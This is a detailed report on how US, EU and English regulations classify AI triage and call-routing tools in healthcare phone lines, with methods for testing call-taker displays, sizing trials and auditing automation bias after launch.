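FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Nurses and pharmacists qualify, but schedulers and service advisors generally don't. Medical assistants are harder to classify because many hold a certificate from a private organisation, which FDA may not accept as a governing body.

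On a plain reading, a clinical recommendation to an unlicensed call-taker can't meet criterion 3, however good the explanation is. FDA discusses patients and caregivers as falling outside the exemption, but it doesn't discuss unlicensed staff. A supplier might argue that the call-taker works under a nurse's supervision. That argument is stronger if a nurse approves each case, as in TriageLogic's service, than if a nurse is only available.

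A product that loses the exemption doesn't automatically need FDA's approval before sale. FDA has separate policies of not enforcing the device rules for some lower-risk software. A buyer should still ask the supplier which policy it relies on, because explaining the tool's recommendations doesn't preserve the exemption when the reader has no licence.

### Decisions without time

Under FDA's approach, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. FDA's examples of medical devices include an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and a stroke tool that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major centre. The cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen would also be a device under this approach, even if it highlighted the words that triggered it.

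The guidance sets no cut-off in minutes. Whether a call is time-critical depends on the urgency of the decision, so a four-minute target alone doesn't make a refill call time-critical. But FDA's reasoning still applies to that call, because a nurse with ten seconds to read the screen can't review much, whether or not the caller is in danger. In its examples of exempt software, FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the recommendation. A supplier who relies on the exemption should be able to show that professionals have that time during a normal working day.

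FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act without a prompt. The Copenhagen dispatchers worked under extreme time pressure and still disregarded some correct alerts, so urgency doesn't always push people towards the software. FDA's position still holds, because a dispatcher who ignores a correct alert hasn't had time to review it either.

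In the invented call, the original screen sends a refill request to the pharmacy and looks like office software. The rewritten screen checks for chest tightness and can recommend an ambulance, so it looks much more like FDA's alarm for a life-threatening condition. A supplier could avoid the device rules by leaving out the red-flag check and adding "This system does not assess symptoms", which would make the product easier to sell but more dangerous to use. Buyers should therefore not treat "not a medical device" as a sign of safety.

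### Office software and health records

Congress made a separate exclusion for software that provides administrative support to a healthcare facility, including appointment schedules, admissions and billing. This exclusion doesn't depend on the reader's licence, so it is the most obvious fit for a tool that helps unlicensed call-takers book appointments or find the right department. It does depend on the software's purpose, so it probably covers a tool that sorts callers by what they want but not one that sorts them by how ill they sound.

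A product can contain both functions that are regulated as medical devices and functions that are not. FDA assesses each function separately, so a supplier's appointment scheduler can fall outside the device rules while the symptom checker in the same product falls under them. The buyer needs to know which function produced each line on the screen.

Federal certification criteria that took effect in 2025 also require developers who supply predictive decision support as part of a certified electronic health record to tell users about the tool's purpose, training data and performance. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so buyers should check the current criteria before relying on them in a contract. The requirements don't cover stand-alone call-centre products. Even where they apply, users get only general information about the model, but a call-taker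 needs to know about the caller on the line.

### Emergency calls under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sends out emergency services or sets their priorities. It also covers emergency patient triage, though the wording is clumsy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer in one paragraph to software that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense, but later treat the triage systems themselves as high-risk.

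The Act doesn't define an emergency call. The Commission suggests borrowing the definition from telecoms law, where an emergency communication goes to a centre that a public authority runs or a member state recognises. A 112 centre clearly fits, but a clinic's appointment line probably doesn't, even though people sometimes ring it with chest pain. The status of an urgent-advice line like NHS 111 would be less clear and might depend on how the country organises its emergency services.

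The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page with examples from the draft, helps with the boundary:

| Inside point 5(d), so high-risk | Outside point 5(d) |
|---|---|
| Software that listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker classify its severity | Software that transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords without classifying the call |
| Software that flags life-threatening calls waiting in a queue | Software that schedules medical appointments |
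| A chatbot that assesses the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services | Software that estimates how long a patient will take to heal, for planning beds |

The distinction between highlighting keywords and classifying calls is thin. Point 5(d) would presumably cover a transcript with a red banner reading "possible cardiac arrest" but not the same transcript with "chest" in bold. Yet a call-taker who sees a single bold word in a page of text may well treat it as an alert.

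There is a good argument that plain routing falls outside the high-risk category. As well as the scheduling example, the Commission excludes software that only identifies which office or person should assess an application for public benefits. That exclusion concerns another part of Annex III, point 5(a), which covers eligibility for public services, including healthcare, but sending a billing query to the billing desk is much the same task. It is harder to argue that routing is plain when it decides who may see a doctor, or how soon.

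Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system from the high-risk class, because the European Commission's draft treats human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems. The Commission also assesses linked components together. If a harmless summariser feeds a routing model and their joint output influences the decision, the two count as one system.

The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. Software that estimates how ill a caller is would therefore be hard to exempt.

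All these examples are provisional. The Commission's consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reports that the final guidelines had not appeared by 20 November.

### What a high-risk system has to explain

Four articles of the AI Act bear on the display:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Supplier | A system transparent enough for the organisation to interpret its output, with instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain an output |
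| 14 | Supplier, and the organisation where the supplier assigns it measures | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or override them |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and notice to people when the system helps make decisions about them |
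| 86 | Organisation using the system | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affected the person |

None of these articles prescribes a format. A highlighted transcript, a rule in plain words or a written rationale could all formally satisfy Article 13, although they differ greatly in how well they expose errors. Article 14 is more useful to a designer because it concerns what the overseer can do. A call-taker who can't tell when "pharmacy queue" is wrong can't interpret it correctly, whatever the screen shows.

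Under Article 26, overseers need the authority to override the system. Unlicensed call-takers should only be able to raise the urgency, so a line that employs them would also need nurses with the authority to lower it.

Under Article 86, a caller with angina whom the line sent to a pharmacy could ask what part the software played. The organisation can answer from its files if it stores the rule, the recorded answers and the call-taker's action. If it stores only a generated rationale, it may give the caller a fluent but false account of what happened.

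The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of 8 July 2026, delayed most of these duties. According to Legal 500, stand-alone systems in Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device may get the later date, because the Commission's draft classifies it under the rules for regulated products if it meets their conditions.

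A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A public emergency line could therefore buy an alert system in 2027 and run it for almost three years before these duties applied. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

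It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in another chapter. The delayed sections also contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so there are probably no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to before December 2027. An organisation that receives a request before then should take legal advice.

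Suppliers also have few technical standards to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the quality management standard for high-risk systems as published and the rest as still in development.

Since 2 August 2026, automated voice systems on ordinary phone lines have had to tell callers that they are talking to AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. Tools that assist a human who gives the final response are exempt. A line that routes callers by their tone of voice must also tell them so. Call-takers would benefit from knowing this too, since a calm caller with chest pain could end up in the wrong queue.

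### England: summaries, scripts and receptionists

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides what counts as a medical device. Its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers software that turns speech into text and other outputs. Under this guidance, a product that only transcribes or summarises a clinical conversation for a clinician to review is not a device, and neither is one that sorts the conversation into fields and prompts the clinician about missing data. These prompts resemble the "Not asked" entries proposed for the invented call.

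A product becomes a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, and marketing can have the same effect. In one pair of examples, two summarisers work identically, but the second is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A supplier can't avoid this classification by printing "not for diagnosis" on a product whose advertising implies the opposite.

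The source of a medical term also matters. The MHRA accepts software as an administrative tool if it matches clinical codes to conditions people mentioned in the conversation, but not if it works out a diagnosis itself. Quoting the caller's "probably a pulled muscle" is within those limits, but displaying "possible angina" when nobody had mentioned angina would almost certainly not be.

All five of MHRA's examples of non-devices involve a clinician who reviews the output, so they don't settle whether a summary for an unlicensed call-taker is a device. Under the guidance, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis if the user is a lay person, which would put the product in class IIa and require certification by an outside body. It is unclear whether a trained call-taker is a lay user. NHS Pathways, the script that health advisors follow, is a class I device, so a supplier would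 struggle to argue that a triage tool for the same staff is not a device.

Two NHS clinical safety standards apply to health software in general, not only to medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Both involve listing hazards, assessing them and recording how the design controls them. A summary that omits a red flag and a call-taker who accepts a wrong route both belong on that list. An explanation can be one of the controls, but then somebody has to show that it works. The MHRA regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects manufacturers to try design changes first.

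NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) is a policy statement for GP practices that want software to answer their phones. NHS England tells them to check the product against DCB0129 and the NHS's general assessment criteria for digital technology. Practices must also plan for failures and keep other routes open for patients who struggle with automated systems. Much of the statement concerns phone contracts and call data. NHS England does not specify what reception staff should see when the software passes them a call, so each practice and its supplier must decide.

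The statement names only the manufacturer's safety standard. SSLMCs, a body that represents GPs, covers the other one in its advice on AI scribes, and adds that a trained clinical safety officer must oversee each deployment. It considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint one and recommends a shared post. (Its advice that any summarising tool must be a medical device predates MHRA's guidance, which supersedes it.)

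UK data-protection law adds a duty to explain some decisions. If software makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The law restricts such decisions further when they use health data. Sending a patient to a pharmacy when they need an ambulance is surely significant. Whether there was meaningful human involvement depends on what the call-taker did. Pressing "accept" on every call, with no practical way to spot an error, is unlikely to count.

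Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that staff can't use a scribe if the patient objects. If the same approach were used on a phone line, call-takers would need a way to handle those calls without a generated summary.

### Where the rules count on review

Several of these rules are based on the assumption that people will review an output if they can. FDA's fourth criterion concerns whether the software is meant to enable review, so a product can meet it even if no nurse ever opens the supporting material. The experiments on reliance give little reason to expect nurses to review outputs, since many participants never opened the sources and some explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

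The EU's treatment of summaries has a similar weakness but includes a helpful condition. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises a conversation about eligibility for benefits if the case handler was present and can check the summary. A call-taker who receives a transferred call was not present for the caller's earlier conversation with a voice system. By analogy, a summary of that conversation shouldn't count as checkable unless the screen also shows the caller's words.

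In England, a large part of the case for leaving summaries outside the medical device rules is that a clinician reviews them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians is concerned that the guidance shifts responsibility onto clinicians and hospital trusts. Both objections are stronger for call-takers, who know less medicine and have less time.

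*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly by NHS England and the MHRA, leaves users responsible for checking the text before anyone relies on it for care, but requires boards to provide training, consider automation bias and monitor the risks. A board that imposed a four-minute target and then blamed the call-taker for not checking would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

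FDA reasons that nobody has time to review an urgent recommendation properly, so the software needs to be regulated as a device. The EU also regulates emergency software closely, but one of its safeguards is oversight by the call-taker, who is short of time. FDA's view fits the evidence on call-takers better. The EU's oversight requirement, Article 14 of the AI Act, could still help if it leads suppliers to build checks that take seconds, such as asking the caller one question.

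### Three tools under three regimes

These classifications assume typical products. A supplier's claims or an extra feature could change any of them.

| Tool | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment routing: sends callers to a desk or clinic by what they ask for | Probably outside the device rules as administrative support. Screening for symptoms could change that | Probably outside point 5(d) under the draft guidelines. A voice system must disclose that it is AI | Probably not a medical device. Clinical safety standards and data-protection law still apply |
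| Nurse-line triage: recommends urgency and destination to a nurse | May be exempt for non-urgent calls if the nurse can review the basis. Detecting emergencies makes it a device | Uncertain. High-risk if it handles emergency calls or counts as emergency triage, and possibly a medical device | Probably a medical device, in class IIa if it gives decisive information for a diagnosis |
| Emergency-call alert: warns of a life-threatening condition during the call | A device, with or without an explanation | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 through the medical-device route | Probably a medical device, and likely to need outside certification |

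## Testing the display before and after launch

A display can satisfy every regulator and still lead call-takers to follow wrong recommendations. The only way to find out whether it does is to test it with them. Asking call-takers whether they like the explanations is quick, but their answers are a poor indicator of whether the explanations improve their decisions.

### Why ratings mislead

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. Its 189 participants practised choosing the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone saw the best age after each of ten practice cases. One group also saw a reason they could reuse, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later. A second group saw text that added nothing, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits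 in the long run, and a third saw no explanation.

Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years for people who had seen useful reasons, 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The difference between useful reasons and none could be due to chance. Yet the two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. "Caller asked for a refill" is the same kind of empty explanation, and staff might well rate it highly.

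People who scored higher on the test rated the practice session more highly, but they had seen their errors after every answer. Call-takers seldom learn where a caller should have gone, so they have less evidence to base their ratings on.

An explanation that people like can also distract them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew attention away from the shift plan that participants were judging. Participants welcomed the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions with them as without, and were no more confident in their decisions. A call-taker might similarly read the software's explanation instead of listening to the caller.

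Ratings of trust are also an unreliable way to test the display. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had first answered the software's questions accepted 52% of its faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. Their general trust in the software was no different and they were more satisfied with it, so a version chosen by survey would have been the one that let more errors through. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites another study in which people preferred and trusted an interface that made their performance worse.

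Staff opinions are still useful for finding text that is hard to read or a field that is missing.

### What to measure

| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | The share of right recommendations that the call-taker acts on |
| Wrong outputs rejected | The share of wrong recommendations that the call-taker doesn't act on, with a separate count of how often the replacement was right |
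| Urgent cases missed | Callers who needed urgent care and went to a slower queue, whatever the software recommended |
| Handling time | The median, and the time taken by the slowest tenth of calls |
| Quality of the conversation | Scores from a rater who doesn't know which display the call-taker had |

The first two are the rates in the joint-accuracy formula, and the results should show them separately. Missed urgent cases need their own count because a call-taker can reject a recommendation of "pharmacy queue" and still send a caller with angina to the appointment desk. For a generated summary, following a wrong output means repeating or acting on a false statement, or never asking about something the summary left out.

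The rater should check whether the call-taker asked the red-flag questions, let the caller finish and made sure the caller understood what would happen next. A new screen can easily make call-takers worse at this, as it did for the Norwegian nurses who asked about location less reliably.

Managers should decide before the test how many unnecessary transfers they would accept to avoid one missed urgent case. If they wait for the results, they can pick whichever ratio favours the product they have already paid for.

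### Running the test

1. **Collect the calls.** Recordings preserve the way callers talk, but a call-taker can't ask a recording anything. A display that prompts questions needs simulated calls, with trained people playing the callers from scripts based on real ones.
2. **Settle the right answers.** Two clinicians decide where each caller should go, and which red flags are present, before they see any output.
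3. **Plant known errors in some of the outputs.** The best source is the product's own past mistakes, including omissions and lost hedges. The software should generate each explanation from the same misreading that caused the error. An explanation left over from the correct version would give the error away.
4. **Assign the displays at random.** Some calls have no output, some have the output alone and some have the output with its explanation. Each planted error should appear both with and without the explanation, to different people.
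5. **Use the real staff and the real time limits.** That means the normal handling-time target, another caller waiting, and a mix of new starters, night staff and sceptics as well as volunteers.
6. **Tell everyone afterwards which outputs were wrong.** The test is also good training.

Planted errors belong only in recorded or simulated calls, never in live ones.

The choice of errors can decide the result of a test. Zheng and colleagues tried two kinds in a pilot with 21 people. Six people caught an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one caught an answer that contradicted its source. The researchers dropped the second kind because almost nobody would catch it in any version, so differences between versions would be hidden. A phone line should keep such errors in its test and report them separately. If nobody catches them with any display, the developer has to prevent them.

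Without calls that show the output alone, testers can't separate the explanation's effect from the output's. These calls are easy to leave out if nobody plans to launch that version. In the staged puzzles Cohen and colleagues set, students scored almost 12 points higher with an explained answer than with no help, but the answer alone accounted for the whole gain.

The calls with no output are the baseline for judging whether the product is worth having. For a transferred call, that baseline should be the line's current practice, which may be to start the conversation over.

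### How many calls

Suppose call-takers follow 60% of wrong recommendations when they see the output alone, and the organisation wants to know whether an explanation reduces this to 45%. By convention, a trial accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and aims for an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting one that does. The number of wrong outputs needed in each arm (the set of calls with one version of the display) is then

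$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, this is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170.

Each arm needs 170 wrong outputs. If the software is wrong on 5% of calls, that requires 3,400 calls per arm, or about 320 hours at the NHS 111 median of 342 seconds per call. If the testers plant errors so that a quarter of outputs are wrong, each arm needs 680 calls, or about 65 hours.

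Both figures assume that every trial is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one call-taker may accept nearly everything and another may check nearly everything, so the tenth call from the same person adds less information than the first call from someone new. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of wrong outputs each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With ten wrong outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9:

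| | Wrong outputs per arm | Calls per arm, 5% wrong | Calls per arm, 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 170 | 3,400 | 680 |
| Ten per call-taker, correlation 0.1 | 323 | 6,460 | 1,292 |

In the second row, each arm needs 33 call-takers. The test would need fewer if everyone used both displays, because each person would serve as their own comparison. But people may carry over what they learn from one display to the other, as Blomberg and colleagues suspected had happened in Copenhagen.

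Differences between workplaces cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes a planned trial of Patchs, software that patients at English GP practices use to send requests online. A simple calculation suggested that three practices with the AI feature and three without would be enough. The researchers chose 20 of each and simulated the trial. Its power was 100% if the practices were all alike, 53% if they differed moderately and 21% under the largest variation they considered. The results of a pilot at two call centres could therefore reflect differences between the centres more than the effect of the display.

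Missed urgent cases need a separate calculation. If call-takers miss none of 50 simulated urgent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### When errors are too common

Planting errors in a quarter of the outputs saves time, but it also makes staff more alert than they will be at work. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that students who knew that 10% of the blood cells they were viewing were cancerous still missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Students missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common.

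The researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real images throughout. The researchers mixed in test images, on which people got feedback about their answers, and varied the share of these that showed cancerous cells. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the real images.

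Labelling cells is very different from handling calls, but the effect probably applies. Call-takers will catch a larger share of errors in a test where 25% of outputs are wrong than in live use, where 5% are. The higher error rate could also distort the comparison between displays, because alert staff may resist a persuasive but useless reason that would mislead them during routine work. One precaution is to run an extra 400 calls at the natural error rate. Those would contain only about 20 wrong outputs, too few to compare displays but enough to reveal a large drop in vigilance.

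### Reading the logs after launch

After launch, the software can log what call-takers do with the display on every call. Collecting these logs takes little effort, but they are easy to misread.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Kinds of call where staff and software disagree | Who was right |
| Edits to a summary | Statements that staff often correct | What is missing, or whether anyone checked an unedited summary |
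| Opened sources | Links that nobody uses | Whether opening them exposed any errors |
| Reading time | A gradual fall in attention | Whether the call-taker was checking or only reading |

A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that call-takers accept everything. Override counts also miss doubt, because call-takers often accept output they suspect is wrong. At the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues explained the planted faults to participants and asked whether they had noticed them. Participants had accepted the faulty passage 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the fault, 90% when they had only suspected a problem, and 92% when they had noticed nothing. A "not sure" button that brings in a nurse would let call-takers act on their suspicions and would record them.

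Reading time is of little use for judging a single call. Among the participants who had answered the software's questions, neither reading time nor the number of sources opened differed detectably between correct and faulty answers. But this group spent an average of 55 seconds on each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other participants, and accepted more faulty answers. A steady fall in average reading time over several months is therefore worth investigating.

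Ignoring the explanation may turn out to be harmless. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often gave explanations little attention, especially when the software agreed with them. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish staff often just glanced at the software's report, and those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own description. Using a few seconds to read that description is sensible, because summaries often drop a hedge or a symptom.

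### Auditing what people accepted

Only an independent check of the calls can show whether staff were right to accept an output. Each month, a clinician should listen to a random sample of calls where the call-taker accepted the recommendation, and decide on the right destination before seeing what the software recommended. A smaller sample of rejected recommendations needs the same treatment. Together they give the rate that matters most:

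$$\text{wrong outputs followed} = \frac{A\,a}{A\,a + R\,b}$$

A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, and a and b are the fractions of each that were wrong according to the audit.

Suppose staff accept 9,000 of 10,000 recommendations. The clinician audits 300 of the accepted ones and finds nine wrong (3%), then audits 100 of the 1,000 rejected ones and finds 20 wrong (20%). That implies staff accepted about 270 wrong recommendations and rejected about 200. They are therefore following about 57% of the software's wrong recommendations, even though only about 3% of the recommendations they accept are wrong.

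The estimate is rough because nine errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 5.6%, which would put the share of wrong outputs that call-takers followed between about 42% and 72%. Auditing more of the calls that mentioned a symptom and went to a low-urgency queue would find more errors for the same effort, but the analyst would then need to weight the results to match the real mix of calls.

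Audits should also compare groups of callers. Alamoudi (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, suggests reviewing the software if the share of urgent cases it detects differs by more than five percentage points between groups, such as speakers of different languages. An audit of a few hundred calls can't detect a gap that small, so a line would have to pool many months of results.

### Habituation and loss of skill

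A falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that call-takers have stopped checking it. If the audit shows that the software is wrong as often as before but call-takers follow more of its errors, they have become used to accepting its output.

Monthly practice calls with known errors would give a faster warning. They may also keep call-takers alert, as the feedback images did for Epping and colleagues' labellers. That is good for callers, but it means call-takers will probably perform better on practice calls than on real ones.

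Loss of skill is harder to see because the software hides it until the software fails. The simplest check is to have call-takers regularly handle simulated calls without the software's output, so managers can compare the results with the no-output calls from the test before launch. A line that skipped those earlier calls has no baseline for this comparison. Another option is to hide the recommendation on a small random share of live calls, while keeping any red-flag warning visible, and have a clinician audit the results.

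A new language model can make all these figures out of date immediately. The supplier should have to give notice of each change in advance, so that the line can repeat its tests with planted errors before the change takes effect.

### Targets and blame

A good display can fail because of how managers judge the people who use it. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, where staff must answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds. Under that pressure, dispatchers cut calls short, and whether they asked about medical history and regular medicines depended on how busy they were.

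Many dispatchers also followed the written triage protocol strictly. If a caller's symptoms match one of its criteria, that "legitimizes" sending an ambulance, even when the dispatcher doesn't think the patient needs one. The dispatchers had no routine way to learn what happened to patients afterwards, so they couldn't tell when their own judgement had been better than the protocol.

Their protocol involved no AI, but a recommendation on a screen can protect call-takers from blame in the same way. If managers investigate every override that goes wrong but blame the software whenever a call-taker follows a bad recommendation, a call-taker with doubts is safest pressing "accept". The display also discourages checking on every call if overriding requires a typed reason and accepting takes one click.

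Some remedies need few resources. Managers can set the handling-time target after the test, using calls in which staff made the checks, instead of promising a time saving in advance. They can require the same amount of typing to accept a recommendation as to override it, review cases where call-takers followed a wrong recommendation as seriously as cases where they overrode a correct one, and tell call-takers how their calls turned out. They should not set individual targets for overrides or opened sources, because people will click on links without reading them.

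### Two evaluations in England

Evidence from everyday use is scarce. Alamoudi cites a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patients' data from routine general practice. Two English projects should add some evidence from everyday use.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, July 2026) is the protocol for a nine-month evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. The researchers are reviewing the literature, interviewing patients, staff and suppliers, and holding workshops. They also plan to sit with six to eight primary care staff as they demonstrate the software at work, which is a good way to learn why people override it.

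One part of the project will recommend what to measure after launch and what should trigger a review, a suspension or a return to the old system. A draft was due to reach the government and NHS England by the end of November 2026, with the final version due a month later and the project due to finish in January 2027. The project will produce a framework but will not measure how often staff follow wrong outputs.

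The Patchs trial tests an AI feature that marks online requests as emergency, urgent or routine and fills in the triage decision, which staff can change. Of 122,504 earlier requests, practices had treated 6.5% as urgent or emergency, and a quarter of those missed the deadline (48 hours for urgent requests, 24 for emergencies). The trial measures whether the AI reduces the share of these requests that miss the deadline over 12 months. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the trial's registry entry, gives a completion date of 30 April 2026 but had no results as of July.

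The trial also shows how hard it is to define a right answer. Brown and colleagues count a prediction as correct if staff leave it unchanged, so the software would get a perfect score at a practice that accepted everything. Staff decisions were also the standard for the early figures, in which the AI detected 84% of urgent and emergency requests in its original test data and 94% at 14 early-adopter practices. If staff at those practices saw the AI's marks first, some of the increase may have come from staff agreeing with the AI rather than from better accuracy.

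The main outcome has the same problem. Suppose a practice has 100 urgent requests and 25 are late. The AI then marks 50 milder requests as urgent, staff don't change the marks, and five of those requests are late. The share of late requests falls from 25% to 20% (30 of 150), which is the improvement the trial is designed to detect, although no urgent patient got help sooner. The researchers also plan to run the AI at the comparison practices, without showing staff the predictions, so that a further analysis can apply the AI's definition of urgency to both groups. This should reveal the problem.

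Brown works part-time for the company that makes Patchs and owns shares in it. The other two investigators have no stake in the company. The team has published its analysis plan and promised an independent steering committee.

A second Patchs study runs from April 2025 to July 2029 and aims to make the AI more accurate, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025). Its main outcome is the F1 score, which combines the share of the AI's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, but doesn't measure how well staff use the software. The company also uses staff's acceptances and rejections to retrain the system, so the next version could learn an error that everybody accepts. The study partly guards against this by checking the new models at practices where the AI is switched off.

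The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that the government expects all users of the app to have AI triage by April 2028, more than a year before the second Patchs study ends. The government's evidence includes a 29% cut in phone queues at one group of practices in Sussex, but nobody has independently published that figure, and it doesn't show whether patients went to the right place.
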